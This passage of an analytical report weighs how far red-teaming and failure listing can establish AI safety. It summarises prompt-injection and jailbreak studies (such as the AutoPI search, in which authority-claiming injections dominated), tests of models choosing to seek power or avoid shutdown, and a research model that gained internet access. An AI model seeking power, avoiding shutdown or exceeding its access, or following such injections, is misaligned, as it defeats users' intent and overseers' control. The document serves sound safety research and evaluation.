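They then took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. They rewrote each for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The language model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them by a fixed method. The researchers tried every attack on five open-weight models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave a usable result. Another language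 model judged the answers.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%), and less often with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). How specific the instructions were made less difference overall, but it mattered a lot for some models. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and only about 5% when they named a particular kind, so a red team using the more specific instructions would have made the model look nearly three times as safe.

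Feffer and colleagues estimate that switching to another area of harm typically changes the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to another target model by about 1.31. If the success rate starts at 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions left out.

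The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to. Examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain the differences. The factor of 1.24 may partly reflect the models themselves, which resist some harms less well than others. The full statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in the results. However, the conclusion about coverage hardly depends on these numbers, since a team that only looks for physical harm won't find much else. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier survey, found that each exercise it examined covered only a limited set of vulnerabilities.

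### Many successes from few techniques

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a program that searches for as many different kinds of prompt injection as possible. It works from a list that sorts injections by how the hidden text is constructed. For example, the text may claim to come from someone in authority, or it may switch to another language. The list has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

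For each scenario, AutoPI works as follows:

1. It tries one standard injection that comes with the test.
2. If that fails, a language model writes a new injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in turn.
3. If those fail too, the model reworks each of them up to three times, using another model's diagnosis of what went wrong.
4. It stops at the first success, or after 529 attempts.

The main test attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks with 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis also ran AutoPI without the list, so that it only reworked the standard injection, as well as rival programs, including PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, both of which train before they attack.

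| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard injection only | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
| AutoPI, using the whole list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, reworking the standard injection | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI did with the whole list, but used a third fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. A developer who looked only at its success rate would learn that the model was easy to break but would miss many of the ways to break it.

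Together, AutoPI and its three rivals made each of the 34 techniques work at least once, though one rival, AutoDojo, ran on only part of the test. They covered the whole list, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that it grows as researchers catalogue new techniques. If the next edition lists 40, the same results will cover 85% of them.

### Training on a narrow set of attacks

Developers train models to resist the attacks that red teams find, so a model can remain vulnerable to attacks the red team missed. As evidence, Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training a model on only two types of attack raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

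*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment that trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks that another program had learned to write. That program had converged on two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. After the training, the model resisted attacks like those in the mixture, but one family of attacks that wasn't in the mixture succeeded more often than before.

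But on average, the narrow training in this pilot helped against fixed attacks that the model hadn't trained on, cutting their success rate from 33.3% to 19.6%. Even an attacker that adapted its injections to the model succeeded less often, at 40.0% instead of 57.5%. The evidence that narrow training can backfire is the rise of five points for one family. That rise could be partly chance, since the researchers used one small model and their main set of fixed attacks had only 420 cases.

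He and colleagues then trained models differently, rewarding the attacking program for finding new strategies and training the model to check whether each planned action followed from the user's request. After this training, six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on two models. In the pilot, adding the check had cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%.

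This is some of the best evidence for Armstrong's hope that a system can learn a general rule from a limited set of patches. The check works on the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite, so the model doesn't have to detect the attack. But the researchers chose the six attacks themselves, and other people may devise attacks they didn't test.

### When success rates can't be compared

People often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are meaningless. They say two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures it accurately.

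One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, against the same model. The researchers took one answer per request for the older method, but 392 for the new one, and counted a success if the most harmful-looking answer was harmful. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is 98%. The new method might be better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

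Chouldechova and colleagues also tried using no jailbreak at all. They took 160 requests from another study and put each one to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study, 50 times. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries. So most of what looked like the power of a sophisticated attack may have come from asking repeatedly. (The two studies used different judges, so even this comparison is rough.)

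Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues think only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers such requests helpfully gets a worse safety score.

Errors by the judge can make two equally safe models look different. In one example, attacks on each model actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

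The same problem affects a comparison by He and colleagues. They tested several defences against prompt injection and report that the strongest attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time, on average, when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they adapted to the defence. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Adapting probably helps attackers, but some of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

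None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether a failure is possible, since one repeatable success settles that.

### What a clean result shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts worked on, warns that the risk isn't necessarily low when a red team finds nothing. The result depends on who was on the team, what their instructions were, how many rounds they had and which tools they used.

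A clean result can still be evidence of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong that evidence is, based on how often a dangerous model would fail the test. Suppose a safe model never gives a certain harmful answer and a dangerous one gives it once in 100 answers. The dangerous model would get through 500 tests without a failure only 0.66% of the time, so a clean result makes the odds that we have the safe model about 150 times higher. If the dangerous model instead gave the harmful answer once in a million answers, it would pass all 500 tests 99.95% of the time, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety.

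Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For common harms, finding no failures can be stronger evidence than reproducing a single failure. Like the 3/n rule, these calculations work only if the tests resemble real use. The tests may not resemble real use if the model detects that it is being tested.

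### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that appear only at the larger scale. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, and the method uses this variation. A query that got a harmless answer in testing may still have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one, so a test can show how close the model came to failing even if it produced no failures.

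The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest *p*.
3. Fit a trend to how *p* rises as queries get rarer, from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000, for example.
4. Extend the trend to the worst query in 100,000, or however many the developer expects.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century. Under this trend, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose *p*, the chance of a harmful answer, is 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third brings it to 3.1, which gives a forecast of about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000. The forecast for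 the worst in 100,000 is about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But some misses were very large, and the typical error (averaged on a logarithmic scale) was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ten.

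They also forecast whether a model given different instructions about its role would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 when none of the instructions in the test had made the model choose the bad option. The 14-point error matters most because a developer needs a forecast when nothing has gone wrong yet.

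*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that Jones and colleagues, to save computing time, mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A model can give the same dangerous information in other words, and the paper offers a less compute-intensive way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using better estimates of *p* in the forecast. OpenAI uses another approach, simulating realistic use and counting the failures, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) this becomes imprecise once the failures are rare enough.

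More accurate estimates of *p* don't help if the test queries lack something that real users will send. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can then be far too low. They forecast how likely a model's response was to begin with an offensive word, using real prompts that had been marked as toxic, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, which also improved the forecasts on the toxic prompts.

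Users who adapt cause the same problem on purpose. As with fuzzing, an estimate from random queries can be far too low for someone who learns from each attempt. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study this. In the AutoPI experiment, reworking the standard injection up to 600 times raised the share of broken scenarios from 10.4% to 68.2%, an increase that a trend fitted to unguided queries can't account for. A low forecast should therefore reduce concern about accidents in ordinary use much more than concern about attackers.

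### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The longest record of what happens when attackers adapt comes from research on image recognition. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini says this research began about ten years earlier, when researchers found that they could make a good image classifier 99% confident that a photo of a cat showed guacamole by changing the photo so slightly that no person would notice.

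Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem. Many proposed defences that worked in their authors' own tests, and Carlini wrote many papers showing that such defences failed. In one example, presented at a leading security conference that year, the defended classifier was right about 92% of the time on ordinary images. An attack should lower that accuracy, but when Carlini ran the paper's own attack, the classifier got nearly everything right. Carlini changed one character in the test to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

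Carlini also looks at the best defences, since any field has some bad papers. These improved steadily until 2020 and then hardly at all for the next four years. One possible reason is that researchers made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

These failures happened in a field where testing is unusually easy. There is essentially one way to attack an image classifier, and a computer can automate it, so Carlini can find out in two days whether a defence works. With language models, nobody can write down a formula for "gives instructions for building a bomb", and researchers have to search through text, where the usual method doesn't apply. Carlini accepts that language models may be easier to defend, because text gives an attacker fewer options than images do, but the worry is that nobody could tell whether a defence had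 worked.

Defences for language models are starting to build a similar record. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study by Nasr and others of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but rose above 90% for most of them once attackers adapted. A new defence reported to stop nearly every known attack therefore still has a good chance of failing against new ones.

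This record is evidence about defences, so it doesn't show how often anyone will attack them or how much damage would follow. Carlini also concludes that if people trying hard to make a model do something can't, the model is unlikely to do it by accident. A strong red team's failure is therefore good evidence that an accident is unlikely too, as long as the team looked for the right thing.

### Results that should raise or lower concern

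If testing keeps turning up new types of failure, that is a good reason to think more remain. With the whole list, AutoPI had made 24 techniques work by the 100th attempt per scenario, 26 by the 133rd, when it had tried every sub-technique once, and 31 by the 529th. Red teams could turn such counts into a Good–Turing estimate if they also reported how many types of failure they had seen exactly once.

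Wei and colleagues got a more reassuring result. Doubling their program's limit from 1,000 attack prompts to 2,000 raised the number of distinct failures it found only from 47 to 49, and removing the limit raised it to 52. With 1,000 prompts, the program had apparently already found most of the failures it was able to find.

After one red-team program stops finding new techniques, a different program might still find more, as happened with AutoPI. When it only reworked the standard injection, it found 20 techniques that worked in the first 100 attempts and no new ones in the next 500. When it worked through the whole list of techniques, it found 31 that worked. A lack of new discoveries is much more convincing when several red teams with different methods have all stopped finding anything new.

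It also matters how quickly success grows with effort. AutoPI's full run against Qwen3.6-35B raised the share of broken scenarios from 10.4% to 42.9%. The same run against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 broke 6 of 97 scenarios, compared with 4 for the standard injection alone. None of the three rival programs broke more than 5. An attacker who gains so little from hundreds of attempts may well give up. The small gain is evidence that Haiku 5.5 is robust, although Qwen3.6-35B wrote AutoPI's injections, and a stronger model might have written better ones.

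Concern about unlisted failures should fall most when a defence stops kinds of attack that its developers left out of training, and holds up after outsiders who know how it works have had time to adapt to it. The defence from He and colleagues has passed the first test but hasn't yet faced the second.

A model that fails red-team tests in new ways every day may still do little harm, because real attackers might lack a red team's motive and persistence. Damianakis and Psounis told their program what the user was doing in each scenario and let it try hundreds of times without risk of getting caught. They say their success rates don't estimate the risk in the real world, where attackers rarely know so much and each failed attempt may give them away.

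## What happened in systems whose failures could not be listed

Older technologies have a record of how often they failed in use and how much damage followed. Web browsers, nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and driverless cars all went into service with incomplete lists of how they could fail. For each, we can ask whether there were unlisted routes to harm, who or what was searching for them, what harm followed and what limited it.

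### How often two people find the same flaw

At the London warfarin clinic, two teams' lists of risks overlapped only a little, which suggested that many risks were on neither list. Two American studies from 2017 measured the same kind of overlap for software flaws.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group held between 2002 and 2016. All used zero-days, which are flaws without a public fix. Outsiders found and disclosed less than 1% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

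Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates among more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with individual rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. An earlier version of the study gave slightly higher rates for Chrome and Firefox because it included repeat reports from the same person and duplicates that Google's testing system had generated automatically.

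Herr and colleagues measured how often people who report flaws to the software's makers, often for a reward, found the same ones. Ablon and Bogart measured the overlap between the flaws one group kept secret and those that everyone else published. They suggest that people who keep flaws secret look for different flaws, with different techniques, than people who publish them. So the overlap depends on how similar the searchers are, as well as on how many flaws there are.

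Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and have six in common. The formula from the warfarin study gives a total of about 1,670, so nearly 1,500 would be on neither list. But if the teams worked on different parts of the program, their lists could overlap just as little even if few flaws remain. Ablon and Bogart say that low overlap may mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both. Each fix helps defenders a lot if flaws are rare and hard to find, but protects hardly anyone if they are dense, because an attacker who loses one flaw can soon find another.

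One way to tell whether a system's flaws are running out is to keep fixing them and see whether discoveries slow down. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined this using seven and a half years of reports about the operating system OpenBSD. Reports of flaws in its oldest code slowly became less frequent, and half of those flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point. Finding and fixing flaws at human speed therefore seems to reduce the number left in code that nobody otherwise changes.

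### The AI bug hunts of 2026

In 2026, developers began to run the same experiment much faster by having AI models search code that people had checked for decades. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the Firefox browser's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found 271 of the 423 in its first evaluation. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning someone might trigger them just by visiting a web page. The bugs AI tools found in Firefox included one that was 15 years old and one that was 20.

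Firefox had hundreds of unlisted routes to harm, many serious. Mozilla rated none of the 271 bugs "critical", its highest rating, which it reserves for serious bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. Someone may have secretly used a few, but there is no sign of harm in proportion to the number of bugs.

This is partly because one bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few powers, so an attacker normally needs a second bug to escape. Some researchers had found ways out by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each escape separately. Mozilla's logs show the AI models trying to escape through prototypes many times and failing.

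Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that the "defects are finite" and that AI will let defenders find them all. Contrary to Yampolskiy, it calls the attack surface large but not infinite. It argues that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and that an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mythos found. It concedes that this may stop being true if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand it.

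A finite number of vulnerabilities can still be large. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed another 167, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Of these, 108 (65%) were high severity, almost the same share as among the 271 in spring. In November, an OpenAI model found 81 more that nobody had disclosed, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

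These totals aren't reliable evidence of a trend. Mozilla used to group memory bugs it found itself under a single entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but now publishes each one separately (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Firefox also moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release covers less time. But the share of serious bugs has held steady, which doesn't suggest that Mozilla's developers have only minor ones left to find.

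The record of curl, a free program for transferring data, is easier to follow because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes running counts. In May 2026 he announced that Mythos had found a single vulnerability. AISLE (2026), which sells a competing system, says the announcement set off a wave of research, and a later release of curl listed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE found six new ones, including the oldest in the project's history. Although Mythos was a strong searcher, its single finding was poor evidence that curl had few vulnerabilities left.

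In late May, curl's developers estimated that they might publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026. By September 18, according to Stenberg's weekly email, they had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting. They published another 24 with the October release, and Stenberg wrote in his November 14 email that 18 were pending for the next one. If those are published before January, the year's total will be about 87.

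In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Stenberg had suggested a better test than counting flaws. If old flaws are running out, the ones people find should increasingly be in recent code, so their age at discovery should fall. In April, neither the average nor the median age of curl's vulnerabilities had started to drop, and Stenberg concluded the project wasn't close to zero bugs.

The severity of the flaws shows more sign of exhaustion. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that new findings tend to be less serious. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Anthropic itself rated 44 of them low and one medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Curl's developers had confirmed five by mid-November and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. However, the October release fixed curl's first high-severity flaw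 since 2023. Somebody had shown that an attacker could use it to run their own code on a victim's computer, though only after a long series of unlucky events.

Curl's developers, exhausted by the reports, refused to accept any during July, which unintentionally tested how urgent the problem was. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, writes that no emergency followed and that no worried company signed up for paid support. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage, but said he would be surprised if they had. A month is short, and a good attack might go unnoticed for longer. Still, the lack of an emergency is some evidence against the view that unlisted flaws quickly turn into disasters.

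The work of checking and fixing flaws now limits defenders. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a company in the field, for one AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would take about $128,000 of engineers' time to review, not counting fixes. Socher hopes that the cost of defending each route will fall along with the cost of intelligence. So far, this has happened much more for searching than for checking and fixing.

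### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Most published software vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of real attacks on about 5.5% of roughly 76,000 vulnerabilities that became public between 2009 and 2018. These flaws were in a public catalogue, and many criminals had the skill and motive to use them. On this evidence, assuming that every exposed flaw would lead to harm would have been wrong about 19 times out of 20.

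The 5.5% includes only detected attacks. Security companies mostly recognise attacks they already know how to look for, and the flaws behind the private group's exploits often went undiscovered by anyone else for years. The true share is therefore higher, perhaps much higher for the flaws that spies prefer, but it would have to be many times higher for most published vulnerabilities to be attacked.

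Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain why so many possible attacks don't happen. Security experts often imagine an attacker who has picked one victim and will try everything, so that the victim is only as safe as their weakest defence. But most internet criminals attack huge numbers of people at once and need to make money on average. If an attack works on a fraction p of targets, gains g from each success and costs c per target, the expected profit per target is

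p × g − c.

Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. An attacker who knows the dog's name can empty the account, so in a weakest-link analysis the customer is in serious danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one customer in a thousand does this, that each such account yields $500, and that finding out a stranger's dog's name takes $10 worth of work. The attacker would then spend $10 per customer to gain an average of 50 cents. An attacker who tried this on a million customers would rob a thousand of them and lose $9.5 million overall.

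This is the best evidence in the record against inferring harm from exposure. The routes exist and people are searching for them to make money, but most routes would cost more to exploit than they would earn. Florêncio and Herley's explanation also lets us identify when to expect harm, which the bare listing argument does not. Attackers will use a route once it becomes cheap enough, or once they care about one particular victim.

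Both exceptions matter for AI. If a language model could find out a dog's name for one cent, the same attack would make 49 cents per customer, or $490,000 from a million customers, even though nobody's password had become weaker. An AI system trying to take over the world would have a single target, so it wouldn't need an attack that was worthwhile on average across many targets. The economics that protect most bank customers would therefore not be reassuring in that case.

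Criminals' profits are also a poor measure of the damage they do. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley says spammers make less than $100 million a year worldwide, while the time they waste for everyone else is worth far more. He also thinks most published estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are worthless, possibly wrong by a factor of more than 100. So we can be fairly sure that attackers ignore most flaws, but we know much less about how much harm they do with the rest.

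In May 2017 the WannaCry program used a single flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel appointments. This route to harm was already known, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw two months earlier, but the victims hadn't installed the fix.

### Predicted and actual accidents

The Space Shuttle losses show that a system can fail in unlisted ways even when nobody is trying to make it fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers tended to say about 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, and all 14 people on board the two had died.

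If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. The engineers' figure implied an average of 1.35 losses over that many flights, so the actual loss of two was unsurprising.

The managers' figure was wrong by a factor of about 1,500, and hardly any of that error came from unlisted routes to failure. Challenger broke up after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. NASA had listed that joint in 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against launching in the cold. Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat it mostly as a maintenance problem.

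A smaller omission did contribute to the loss of Columbia. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and estimated that a tile failure had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight. They attributed part of that risk to falling debris. The foam that destroyed Columbia broke a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, which their study didn't cover. Adding the panels to the list would have helped, but NASA already knew that foam hit the shuttle and had wrongly concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

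Nuclear power has a longer record, but it is harder to interpret. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in three major accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Some counts are higher because they include partial melting in small or experimental reactors.

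| | Predicted | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle losses, managers' estimate | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 flights |
| Shuttle losses, engineers' estimate | about 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 flights |
| Reactor core melts, 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 5 in about 21,000 reactor-years |

The record suggests that the study's estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but doesn't prove it. Five cores have melted where the study would have led people to expect one, but the three at Fukushima had a common cause, so it's fairer to count three accidents. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, three or more would still happen in 21,000 reactor-years about 9% of the time. The study looked at American reactors, which have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one melted core. Its figure implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time.

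Nobody can say exactly how much of this gap comes from omitted routes and how much from wrong numbers, but the accidents give some idea. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The 1975 study had listed small leaks of this kind and estimated that they contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. It covered in much less detail how operators could make an accident worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis. The operators at Three Mile Island wrongly thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling.

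The Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. Its operators had disabled safety systems for a test, and when they pushed the control rods in to shut the reactor down, a flaw in the rods made the power jump instead. Soviet designers already knew of this route to harm because they had seen the effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was.

The tsunami that flooded Fukushima was about 14 metres high, but the plant was designed for less than six. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that waves there could reach 15.7 metres. Its managers doubted the result and asked for more study instead of building defences. Tsunamis were already a listed route to harm, but the design height was too low. However, most risk studies of the time omitted the possibility that a single event could disable several reactors at once, because they analysed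 one reactor at a time.

In all of these accidents except perhaps Columbia, somebody had described the main route to harm beforehand. The seven teams that analysed the ammonia plant also agreed more about the list of possible failures than about the numbers. An organisation that wants to know how safe its system is may learn more from checking the numbers for known failures than from brainstorming new ones.

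The plants differed greatly in what limited the harm. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, which kept in nearly all the radioactive material, whatever the operators had done wrong. Chernobyl had no comparable building, and its accident was by far the worst of the three.

### A city without traffic lights

Driverless cars constantly meet situations that nobody listed, such as a parade or a sofa in the road. Their makers therefore give them a fallback, usually to slow down, stop and ask a person for help.

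On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark. Waymo's self-driving cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. According to Waymo, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars sat at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

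Waymo had planned for a dark traffic light and for a car that needed help, but not for hundreds of help requests at the same time. Nothing was searching for this combination. The cars' fallback was to stop, which is usually less dangerous than driving on when a car can't determine how to proceed. Stopping caused traffic jams but kept the harm mostly to those jams, which could have been much more serious if they had held up fire engines.

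A fallback sometimes includes steps after stopping, and those can go badly wrong. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, another company. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the type of collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but a fallback can cover situations nobody has listed only if it is safe in those situations too.

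AI developers have started to use fallbacks of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

### What the record leaves out

These systems are a biased sample because they all stayed in use long enough to build up a record. Including hydrogen passenger airships would make the history of flight look much worse, but they disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, so few people think of them when they ask how safe aircraft are. The bias is total for the outcome that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most, because nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. The fact that no past technology has done so is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

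Catastrophes are also too rare to give precise rates. With three major reactor accidents in 21,000 reactor-years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,400 reactor-years to one in 34,000. Reactors have been running since the 1950s and engineers understand them well, whereas we have no data on accidents with superintelligent AI.

Nearly all the attackers in these records were human, and human attackers are slow. Ablon and Bogart found that they took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. By November 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and built 948 working exploits that gave an attacker greater privileges on the machine. A fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*,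 says that Mozilla has found signs that the language model GLM 5.3 can use a Firefox fix to work out how to attack older versions.

If exploits come to take almost no time or money to produce, criminals may start to use some of the roughly 95% of published flaws that earlier attackers seem to have ignored. Defenders can use the same tools to search their own code before they release it, so total harm may not rise. But the low exploitation rates of 2009 to 2018 depended on how much time and money an attack took then, and anyone who relies on those rates today should check whether that has changed.

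## Security arguments that need no list of attacks

The containment building at Three Mile Island limited the harm from the accident, although nobody had predicted what the operators would do wrong. Computer security engineers can't predict every attack either, so they want the same kind of protection. They can permit only what they know to be safe, prove that a property holds for every input, or limit the damage a successful attack can do. Each method depends on a few assumptions that engineers can write down and try to check, rather than on a complete list of attacks.

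### Permitting only what is known to be safe

A firewall decides which connections from the internet may reach a network. Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* describes how early network managers set up their firewalls. They blocked a few services they knew were risky, such as remote login and file transfer, and let everything else through. Ranum calls this "default permit". If somebody found a flaw in another service, attackers could exploit it until the manager added that service to the list of blocked services.

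Under *default deny*, the manager lists the services the network needs, such as web pages and email, and the last rule rejects everything else. Each connection carries a port number from 0 to 65,535 that indicates its service. A manager who opens two ports closes the other 65,534, without needing to know what anyone might have tried through them.

Ranum calls listing attacks "enumerating badness". When he wrote the essay in 2005, a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts counted 200 to 700 new threats a month. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. If it had been set to run only those, it would have blocked all the viruses, including any that nobody had written yet.

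He found that the same idea helps with detection. The first version of his firewall's log analysis looked for known signs of trouble. The second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest, which turned up problems he would never have thought to look for.

Default deny works if all traffic passes through the firewall, the firewall follows its rules, and the permitted services are safe. The last assumption is usually the weakest, because an attacker can send a malicious request to a permitted web server. To address this, Ranum advised an online bank to permit less. The bank's equipment passed on only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and sent everything else to a locked-down server. He says the site has held up well, though he is assessing his own work.

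Ranum also reports the usual objection, that a large company's network is too complicated for anyone to list what it needs, and replies that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing. That reply is fair for a network that runs 30 programs, but less fair for a system that people buy because it can do things nobody planned.

### Proving a property for every input

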